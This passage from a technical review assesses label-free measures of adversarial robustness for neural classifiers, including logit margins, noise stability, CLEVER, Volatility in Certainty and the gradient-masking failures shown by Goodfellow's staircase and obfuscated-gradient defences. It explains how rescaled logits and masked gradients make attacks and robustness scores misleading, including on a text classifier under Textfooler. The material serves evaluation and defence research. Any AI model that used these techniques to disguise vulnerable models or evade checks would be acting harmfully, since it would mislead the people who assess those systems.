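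Even a good score can leave an operator with many alarms. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 inputs are vulnerable, which is realistic for many of these networks, and that a threshold that catches 95% of them has a false alarm rate of 20%. It would flag 475 vulnerable inputs and 100 robust ones. The operator would have to send all 575 to a person, and 25 of the 425 inputs that pass would still be vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, using the margin to decide which inputs should go through a full attack or a formal proof.

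The operator also has to set the threshold separately for each network, because the logit margin that caught 95% of the vulnerable inputs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.2 to 11 across networks. Setting it requires attacking a small sample of inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a few hundred images, chose a threshold from the results, and estimated robust accuracy as the share of test images that were correctly classified and above the threshold. With 300 attacked images, the estimate was on average within two percentage points of the AutoAttack figure for most networks. Counting all the images above the threshold would estimate perturbation stability instead, without labels.

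#### Where it failed

The two networks with weak correlations come from Ding et al. (2020) and Xu et al. (2023). Both groups trained their networks to enlarge input margins directly, which may explain the weak correlations, because such training can move the boundary away from an input without increasing the logit margin to match. But an l2 network from Ding et al. had a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 96%, so this training does not always produce a poor ranking.

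To remedy this, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the features that feed the last layer. They used 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated by attack. This learned "pseudo-margin" raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The false alarm rate fell from 83% to 51% for the first and from 83% to 33% for the second. The features therefore contained at least some information about the input margin that the logit margin did not reflect. The method needs no labels, but it needs a few thousand attacks, and an operator would have to attack some inputs first to learn that it is necessary.

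A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. It limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary, but not how small. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, an input 0.1 from the boundary can have a margin of 1 while an input 0.2 away has a margin of 0.5. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a stronger condition, that the layers before the last preserve the distance between an input and the nearest boundary point up to a constant factor. In their experiments, the distance between the features of those two points correlated with both the logit margin and the input's distance from the boundary, as expected if the condition holds. They also warn that training long after a network fits its data can draw all the features of a class together, which might erase the differences that make the margin informative.

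#### Ordinary networks

Ngnawé and colleagues left out networks in which nearly every input is vulnerable, so none of the 47 networks had ordinary training. The results therefore do not show whether the logit margin works for ordinarily trained networks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours, also describes input margins as uninformative in such networks.

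At smaller perturbation sizes, though, an ordinary network's inputs differ in vulnerability. Liang and Huang's ordinary ResNet-18 had 37.0% robust accuracy at an l∞ size of 1/255. Whether logit margins could identify the images that withstood the attack is still an open question.

A vulnerable input lies close to the decision boundary but may be on the correct or the incorrect side, so a small margin does not indicate whether the prediction is wrong. Novak and colleagues found a similar limit for individual images, some of which were misclassified despite having very small Jacobian norms.

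### Estimating noise stability for one input

Han and colleagues rank inputs by noise stability instead, using their linear approximation of the network. For each rival class j, they calculate

zⱼ = gⱼ / (σ‖∇gⱼ‖),

where gⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. This is the first-order estimate of the distance to that class's boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With two classes, the estimated noise stability is Φ(z).

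With more than two classes, adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would double-count any perturbation that crosses several. Han and colleagues therefore use the multivariate normal distribution, which accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

The simplest version uses the gaps and gradients at the input itself. A more accurate one averages them over noisy copies of the input, which gives the linear function that best fits the network over the range of the noise. About five copies are enough, whereas simulation needs around 10,000 because it records only whether each copy changes class. If 1% of copies change class, 500 copies will contain about five changes, give or take two. The averaged version uses the size and slope of every gap at each copy, and calculates the small probability of a crossing from the normal distribution. If the boundary is curved, this version has an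 error that more copies don't remove.

Simulation took 35 seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 images processed in batches on a GPU, while the averaged version took 2 seconds and the simplest version took less than one. The estimates were most accurate for weak noise and for networks trained with a gradient penalty, which are closer to linear.

Han and colleagues ran no attacks, so their experiments do not show how many of the inputs with low noise stability are also among the easiest to attack. But with two classes, the simplest version of the formula ranks inputs by their first-order distance to the boundary, whatever the noise level. Where the network is nearly linear, this is also the order in which an l2 attack would succeed.

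With ten classes, ranking inputs by noise stability can give a different order from ranking them by the perturbation an attacker needs, even for a linear network. An input with one boundary at a distance of 2σ and the others far away has a noise stability of 97.7%. If another input has nine mutually perpendicular boundaries, all at 2.2σ, its noise stability is only 88%, although an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change its predicted class. Han and colleagues found that real boundaries are far from perpendicular, which changes the size of this effect.

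They compared noise stability with softmax confidence, the probability of the predicted class. The two were not strongly correlated in ordinary networks and only moderately correlated in networks trained with the gradient penalty. This is indirect evidence that logit margins, which are closely related to confidence, would also be less informative about vulnerability in ordinary networks.

A further experiment by Han and colleagues is less convincing, because it mainly shows that images with high and low noise stability look different. They selected the 25 CIFAR-10 images in each class with the highest noise stability and the 25 with the lowest, then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. The network was right on 92% of the held-out images, compared with 58% when they formed the groups by softmax confidence. They conclude that noise stability identifies vulnerable images better,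 but the held-out set contained only 50 images. The images with low noise stability tended to have dull colours and objects that blended into the background. Han and colleagues had also expected noise stability to correlate with accuracy, but they did not find a correlation.

### Detecting an attack that has already happened

A measure that finds inputs an attacker could exploit can still miss inputs an attacker has already changed successfully. A clean photograph near the decision boundary is vulnerable even if nobody attacks it, while an attacked photograph may lie deep inside the wrong class and have a large logit margin.

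The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues used to estimate input margins had very small logit margins. For every network they report, at least 99% of these examples fell below the detection threshold. This was an easy test, because the examples come from a search for the nearest boundary point, where the top two logits are almost equal. An attacker with perturbation budget left can continue past the boundary until the wrong class has a large lead. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade the threshold to future work.

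If the slope has a known limit, checking the margin can guarantee detection of successful attacks below a certain size. Suppose that every clean input has a logit margin of at least 3 and that the gap between any two logits changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. No perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change a prediction. A perturbation of 0.5 might, but it can reduce the original class's lead by at most 5, so the new class leads by at most 2. A detector that flags every margin below 3 would catch any successful attack shorter than 0.6, which is twice the distance within which predictions cannot change.

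*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) develops this connection between certified robustness and certified detection, and points out that any training that enlarges clean margins also improves the method's detection guarantee. Without a useful limit on the slope, detection is much harder. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that anyone with a reliable detector for perturbations up to a given size could build a classifier that is robust up to half that size, given enough computation. A detector that needed little computation and worked against every attack would therefore be surprising.

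#### Volatility in Certainty

Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, propose a score for a whole batch of inputs. For each input they take the certainty δ, which is the highest class probability minus the second-highest. They sort the certainties from lowest to highest and calculate, for each neighbouring pair,

vₖ = (log(δₖ₊₁ / (δₖ + 10⁻⁶)))².

VC is the average of these values over the middle 60% of the sorted list. Neighbouring certainties of 0.50 and 0.80 give a value of 0.22, while 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.003. A batch with similar certainties throughout the middle of the list therefore has a low VC.

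They tested the score with the single-step fast gradient sign method. In one experiment, they replaced a growing number of images in batches of 1,000 with copies attacked at a perturbation size of 0.1. In the other, they attacked the whole test set and raised the perturbation size from 0 to 0.03. The table gives the ordinary correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of VC.

| Network | Accuracy on clean validation images | Correlation as more images are attacked | Correlation as the attack gets stronger |
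|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.2% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.4% | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| VGG-style convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | −0.89 | −0.85 |

Each correlation comes from one network under a single attack of increasing severity. Accuracy falls and VC rises because both respond to the attack. Any other quantity that changed steadily with the attack's severity would also correlate strongly with accuracy, and Hemmati and colleagues did not check whether average certainty, a simpler measure, correlates as strongly as VC. The results suggest that VC could warn an operator that something has happened to a batch of images. They do not show whether a network with a low VC on clean images is harder to attack, or which images in a batch are vulnerable.

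The warning has weaknesses that follow from the formula. If an attack made every prediction wrong with the same high certainty, VC would be close to zero. A longer attack that pushes images well past the boundary might nearly do this, so a test with a single-step attack gives little evidence of how VC would respond to a determined attacker. VC also depends on batch size. Doubling the number of inputs roughly halves the gaps between neighbouring certainties, which cuts VC to about a quarter, so an operator can compare VC only between batches of equal size.

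### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) use "robustness" to mean how far the model could change before its prediction for a given input changes, whereas measures of input stability keep the model fixed and change the input. They reason that a model learnt from limited or unrepresentative data is probably somewhat wrong, so a prediction deserves more trust if it would stay the same despite a large error in the model.

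Their method applies to generative classifiers, which assign a joint probability p(c, f) to every combination of a class c and a set of features f. They mix the learnt distribution with an arbitrary one, giving the arbitrary one a weight of ε, and look for the smallest ε that can change the prediction. The most damaging choice puts all of the arbitrary distribution's probability on the strongest rival class together with the features of the given input. Let Δ be the difference between the joint probabilities of the predicted class and that rival. The rival catches up when ε/(1 − ε) = Δ, so the robustness of the prediction is

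Δ / (1 + Δ).

This formula needs no label and resembles a margin, but it depends on joint probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns joint probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 to one patient's record, and 0.0003 and 0.0001 to a much rarer record. The classifier is 75% confident in both predictions, but the robustness is about 0.02 for the common record and 0.0002 for the rare one. The measure therefore gives low scores to unusual inputs, even if small changes to their features would never alter the prediction.

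Detavernier and De Bock also define a local measure, which perturbs each component of the model separately, such as the frequency of each class. They test how well both measures find wrong predictions, but not whether the measures predict vulnerability to attack. The test discards predictions one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and averages the accuracy of those that remain.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, ran this test on 14 small datasets, comparing the measures with six estimates of uncertainty. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, the local measure had the best score on six datasets, more than any other measure. That count overstates its lead, because the uncertainty estimates also competed with one another. Against one of them alone, the average entropy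 of ten classifiers trained on resampled data, the local measure won on six datasets and lost on eight. When the researchers trained on only 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, it won on ten. This fits the idea that robustness to changes in the model matters more when the model is likely to be wrong. The formula based on Δ usually did worse, perhaps because it depends strongly on how common an input is.

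The earlier *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of an input's positions in the two rankings, with weights chosen on labelled training data. The combination usually performed best or close to it. On a breast cancer dataset, discarding the 10% of predictions it ranked least reliable left fewer than half as many errors as discarding the same share by uncertainty alone.

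These results concern naive Bayes and one related family of classifiers, with features that take only a few values. The formula does not apply to an ordinary image network, because such a network outputs the probability of each class given the image but not the probability of the image itself. Detavernier and De Bock hope to extend the local measure to more complex models, including image classifiers.

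## Cases that mislead the measures

A classifier can have a high stability score and still be easy to attack, or it can keep the same answer when the answer should change. Researchers have documented three causes: the scale of the outputs, gradients that don't reveal nearby adversarial examples, and perturbations that alter the true class. Ordinary training choices can produce either of the first two by accident.

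### Output scale

The earlier linear classifier, with weights 3 and 4, has a slope of 5. At an input where its score is 1, the probability of the predicted class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731. The gradient of that probability has length p(1 − p) times the slope, which is 0.197 × 5 ≈ 0.98. Multiplying the classifier's score by ten leaves the boundary 0.2 away but raises p to 0.99995. The slope rises to 50, but p(1 − p) falls to 0.000045, so the length of the probability's gradient shrinks to 0.0023.

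The table shows how the same change affects other quantities. The output divergence is the KL divergence between the probabilities at the input and those after a step straight towards the boundary.

| Quantity | Original | Score multiplied by ten | The classifier looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 10 | Safer |
| Slope of the score | 5 | 50 | More vulnerable |
| Gradient of the class probability | 0.98 | 0.0023 | Safer |
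| Output divergence, step of 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.0064 | Safer |
| Output divergence, step of 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.58 | More vulnerable |
| Logit margin divided by slope | 0.2 | 0.2 | The same |
| Noise stability at σ = 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | The same |

Output divergence can be too low or too high, depending on the step size. After a step of 0.1, which stops short of the boundary, the rescaled classifier still assigns nearly all its probability to the same class. A step of 0.25 crosses the boundary, and the rescaled classifier then assigns high probability to the other class.

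Dividing a margin by its gradient cancels the scale only if both are computed from the logits. With probabilities instead, the gap between the two classes is 0.462 and its gradient is 1.97, so the ratio is 0.235, fairly close to the true distance. After the rescaling, the ratio is about 220.

Shrinking the outputs also flattens the probabilities. Dividing the score by ten instead gives a probability gradient of 0.12. The gradient is largest, at about 1.12, when the score is multiplied by roughly 1.5. A very overconfident network and a very underconfident one can therefore both look stable.

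Like rescaling the logits, adding the same function of the input to all of them changes their gradients but no prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can take almost any form without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adding such a function can change the Jacobian of the logits but not the gaps between them.

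*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, examined a published CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so far apart that almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the usual loss, and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective.

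The zeros come from rounding. With two classes and single-precision numbers, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17, and the other probability rounds to exactly 0 at a margin of around 100. The loss gradient is then exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the input unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this fault in ballot-reading networks, which often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 after training.

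Croce and Hein's remedy was to base the attack on a ratio of logits instead of the usual loss. On a correctly classified image, the ratio is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 it is 2/4 = 0.5, and multiplying all three by ten leaves it unchanged. A modified version of this loss also worked on the ballot networks. The ratio is a good target for a search, but it doesn't measure distance because it contains no information about how fast the logits change with the input.

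The scale of the logits can also mislead attack searches that only compare output probabilities. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) multiplied the logits of a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. This changed none of its predictions, so its accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under Textfooler, an attack that alters words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. They then divided the logits by a temperature fitted so that the network's confidence matched its accuracy. Adversarial examples produced by attacking this rescaled copy brought the original network's accuracy back down to 17.82%.

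The same thing happened by accident in one published form of adversarial training, where a step that normalises gradients made the networks extremely confident. Accuracy under Textfooler was 56.54% before the attacker corrected the temperature and 18.36% afterwards, hardly better than with ordinary training. All of these figures use labels, but a label-free measure that relies on a similar search would have improved for the same reason.

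Changing the temperature during training is different, because the network's weights adapt to it. Raina and colleagues trained a network at a temperature of 200, and its accuracy under Textfooler after correction was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for a network trained the same way at a temperature of 1.

### Gradient masking and CLEVER

Extreme scale is one cause of gradient masking, in which the gradients near an input are useless for finding nearby adversarial examples. Masking affects every measure that relies on those gradients. If the gradients are zero, the Jacobian norm is zero, a PGD search for the largest output divergence stays at its starting point, and the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is infinite.

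CLEVER is the best-documented case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate how large a perturbation an attacker needs without running an attack. For one input and one rival class, it works as follows:

1. Take the gap g between the top logit and the rival's logit.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, compute the length of g's gradient at each point, and keep the largest.
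3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the local Lipschitz constant of g.
5. Divide the value of g at the input by this constant. If the result exceeds the ball's radius, use the radius instead.

The input's score is the smallest result over all rival classes. Computing it requires no label, but takes 4.6 million gradients for a CIFAR-10 image with nine rivals. The division is the same as in Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee, but uses a statistical estimate instead of a proven limit on the slope.

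The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its distribution function is

exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a,

and a is the end point that CLEVER needs. Weng and colleagues tested the fit for each image, and the batch maxima were consistent with the distribution in nearly every case. That test covers only the gradients in the sample, whereas a is an extrapolation beyond them.

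The score was compared with attacks on 11 networks. The table gives average l2 results for the eight smaller ones. "Distilled" networks were trained on another network's softened probabilities, and "bounded" networks have an activation function with an upper limit. Both techniques were published as defences.

| Network | Perturbation found by the attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.113 | 0.819 |
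| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, bounded | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Every score is below the perturbation that the attack needed, as a lower bound should be. In 9 of 12 pairs of networks trained on the same data, the attack also needed a larger perturbation for the network with the higher score. On MNIST, however, distillation raised the score by 20% but the perturbation needed by only 3%. Weng and colleagues still took the distilled networks' higher scores as a sign that they were more robust.

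Other results in the same paper show that the score is not a lower bound. For 25% of the images on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score exceeded the perturbation found by an attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small. It was not small for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network when the attack aimed at the runner-up class, where the average score was 0.599 but the attack succeeded with an average perturbation of 0.262.

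The sampling may partly explain the result. The ball has a radius of 5, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of its volume lies close to the surface. A point drawn uniformly from it has a chance of about 10⁻²⁷ of being within 4.9 of the centre. The sampled gradients therefore come from points much farther from the image than the nearest adversarial examples, and would miss a steep region close to the image.

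#### Goodfellow's staircase

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) showed how to defeat the score completely. Put a function in front of the network that rounds each pixel up to one of 255 evenly spaced levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

Digital images usually have about this many levels, so the network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as easy to attack. But h is flat everywhere except at the jumps, which random points never hit. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the score takes its maximum value, 5. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network in the table, that score would be about 26 times the average perturbation the attack needed.

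CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz-continuous function, which a staircase function is not, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. As the ramps narrow, the chance that any sample lands on one approaches zero.

For a large input, this smooth version needs extremely narrow ramps. CLEVER draws 512,000 samples for each rival class, each with 3,072 pixel values, and a sample's gradient is nonzero if even one of its values lies on a ramp. The samples would probably miss every ramp only if the ramps took up no more than about one part in ten billion of each step. If the ramps were a fifth as wide as the steps, about 600 values in every sample would lie on a ramp, where the slope is five times steeper. The sampled gradients would then be about 2.2 times as long as without the staircase, and the score would fall. The practical threat is therefore the plain staircase, even though the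 smooth version settles the mathematical question.

Goodfellow's other argument is about computer arithmetic. Rounding turns every non-constant function into a staircase with very small steps, and saturated units can have a gradient of exactly zero. Goodfellow points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and CLEVER gives no warning when these problems occur, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

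#### What the reply settles

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They say they always use logits, which avoids the saturated softmax. For a staircase or similar step in front of the network, they borrow backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the input through the rounding step as usual but treats the step's derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. This gives the network's own gradient at the rounded input.

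In tests on a 121-layer ImageNet network, cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and applying JPEG compression each lowered the score rather than inflating it. The drop was between 19% and 28%, depending on the step and the target class.

The reply also introduces a second-order version of the score, computed from the slope at the input and the largest curvature in the ball, which is estimated by sampling. If that estimate were a true upper limit on the curvature, the score would be a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original for 24% to 82% of the images, depending on the target class, and all the average scores stayed below the attack's average perturbation.

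The second-order version doesn't help against masking. A staircase function has no curvature between its jumps either, so sampling would again find nothing. The second-order version also requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

BPDA solves the problem when the evaluator knows about a rounding step and can replace it with something smooth. Weng and colleagues accept this restriction because they intend CLEVER for designers who have full access to their own network. Their conclusion that the results remedy Goodfellow's concerns goes too far, because BPDA can't correct masking that nobody has noticed, such as saturation deep inside a network, and the score is still an estimate of a bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise judged that the method has "a soundness problem". CLEVER can be a reasonable estimate for a network with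 informative gradients, but whether they are informative has to be established some other way.

#### Defences that relied on masking

Masked gradients had also been causing attacks to fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs of robustness that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

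They found three ways in which the defences made gradients useless, and each needed a different attack:

- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. BPDA, which they developed for this purpose, replaces the derivative with that of a similar smooth function.
- Some changed the image or the network at random, so that a single gradient was misleading. The attack averages gradients over many random draws.
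- Some ran a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The attack rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

Five of the seven defences had an accuracy of 5% or less under these attacks, and the others had 9% and 55%. Adversarial training with PGD, the better-known of the two defences without masking, kept 47%.

Masking is still a problem. *MoCo-EA* (2026) rounds every pixel value to the nearest fifth, a version of Goodfellow's staircase with only six levels. Gradient-based attacks became unreliable against this network, while a search that evolves a population of perturbations worked much better. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and gradient-free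 attacks. Another kept most of its accuracy under all of these attacks, so compression does not always work by masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system.

### Stability where the answer should change

Every stability measure depends on the assumption that a small perturbation does not change the true class. When a perturbation does change it, a classifier that keeps its originally correct prediction is now wrong, but the mistake improves its stability score.

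Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could change the class-determining content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, connected this with robustness to small perturbations. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that its true class is different but the classifier's prediction is the same. A constant classifier is the extreme case, because its prediction never changes and so every change to an input's true class produces such an example.

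A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so the classifier ignores nearly all changes smaller than 0.5 and is very stable. But adding grey strokes with values just below 0.5 can turn a 1 into a 4. A person reads the result as a 4, but the thresholded image is the same as before.

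The fault can also exist in a classifier with nearly perfect test accuracy. Suppose one class consists of points at distance 1 from the origin in 500 dimensions and the other of points at distance 1.3. A classifier that uses only 490 of the coordinates to compute the distance gets almost every random test point right. For a typical point of the inner class, the squares of the ten ignored coordinates add up to about 0.02. Raising that sum to 0.71 moves the point by about 0.70 and puts it on the outer sphere. The point then belongs to the other class, but the prediction can't change because the classifier doesn't use those coordinates.

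#### Experiments with redrawn digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether training for robustness makes this fault worse. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program applied small rotations, shifts and similar changes to the training images of other digits and picked the result closest to the original. It then moved the original towards this neighbour within an l∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw an image agreed on a new digit.

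With a limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the label people gave to 21% of the digits. With a limit of 0.4, it changed 37%. Hand-made changes at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. The next table shows how often several networks agreed with the new human labels on the program's successful examples. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that thresholds its input.

| Network | Limit of 0.3 | Limit of 0.4 |
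|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l∞ | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

These percentages come from only about 20 and 40 images, but all the robust networks did worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against l∞ perturbations of increasing size, up to 0.4. As the size increased, the networks became steadily more robust in the usual sense but agreed with people less often. Even networks trained against perturbations smaller than 0.1 did worse on these examples than an ordinary network.

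The earlier study by Jacobsen and colleagues is weaker evidence for this. All of its networks, including the ordinary one, failed on nearly all of the l∞ examples, so it could not show that robust training had increased failures on that kind of change.

A certificate does not protect against these examples, because it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, even when people would label the changed image differently. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven, for at least 87% of the test digits, to give the digit's original label to every image within 0.4 of it. On all 100 of the program's examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

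The limit of 0.4 is very large for digits. A perturbation of that size can fade a stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the background from 0 to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. At a limit of 0.5, every image can be changed to the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be stable on digits from two different classes.

A network can be stable under perturbations large enough to change the true class and still do well on the test set if it relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the class. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the true class is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, x₂, is always 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the collected data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its prediction. But shifting x₁ by just over 0.5 can change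 the true class without affecting the output. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar feature because it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones discourages such shortcuts. It raised agreement with people, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

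For photographs, the evidence mostly shows that the problem could occur. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a change of l2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is stable to every change of that size would give both pictures the same label. They also cite CIFAR-10 experiments in which l∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people and perturbations of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Both are more than three times the usual limit of 8/255, so the problem is probably less serious at that limit than in the MNIST experiments.

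#### Why stability scores cannot reveal it

A network may give the same output for an image of a digit and an altered copy. This stability is correct if people still read the copy as the same digit, but an error if they read it as another. Any measure computed only from the network and the two images has the same value either way, so telling the cases apart requires knowing the class of the altered copy.

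Labels for the original images don't help either. Robust accuracy is computed as if every image in the ball had the class of the centre, so it would also count the altered digit as a success. A distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because one could then label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

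### Checks for each failure

The easiest failure to check for is sensitivity to logit scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten, or by a tenth, leaves the predictions unchanged. If the measure changes, it can't be used to compare networks unless their logits have a common scale. For a measure that depends on a search, the search also needs to be run on copies of the network with several different temperatures, and every perturbation it finds needs to be tested on the original. The lowest stability over all the temperatures is the safest estimate. Raina and colleagues recommend the same procedure for attacks. One temperature may not be enough to reveal that a network's resistance is only apparent. Fitting the temperature of an underconfident network to labelled data lowered its accuracy under one attack only from 32.18% to 31.52%, while a direct search for the most damaging temperature lowered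 it to 21.98%.

For masking, Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. An operator can look for them without labels by attacking the predicted class:

- A single-step attack changes more predictions than one with many steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients changes more predictions than one that does.
- Some predictions survive an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds changes of class that gradient-based attacks miss.
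- A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase the number of changed predictions.

An unlimited attack also exposes a constant classifier, because the classifier's predictions never change. Random sampling is a weak test on its own, since random noise rarely produces an adversarial example, even for a very vulnerable network. A gradient-free search is a stronger test. For one defence that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 32% under the best of three gradient-based attacks and 20% under Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack.

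One can test the gradients directly by comparing them with the change in the logits over a step as large as the perturbation of interest. Goodfellow's staircase has a gradient of zero, but with 255 levels, a step of 8/255 crosses eight of them and changes the logits about as much as it would without the staircase.

A network can pass these tests and still be vulnerable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the five signs don't cover every kind of masking, although researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised CIFAR-10 network had 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and 81.81% under Square Attack, the order expected from informative gradients. It still doesn't treat the lower figure as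 a worst case, because attacks transferred from other networks suggested that a stronger attack might succeed more often.

Detecting excessive stability requires people to look at altered inputs. They can make changes within the perturbation limit that clearly alter the class, then count how often the prediction doesn't change to match. A small sample can be enough, since 50 hand-made digits revealed the problem in the certified network. If people can change the class of many inputs within the limit, the limit is too large for stability at that size to be desirable, and the operator should lower it before comparing networks.
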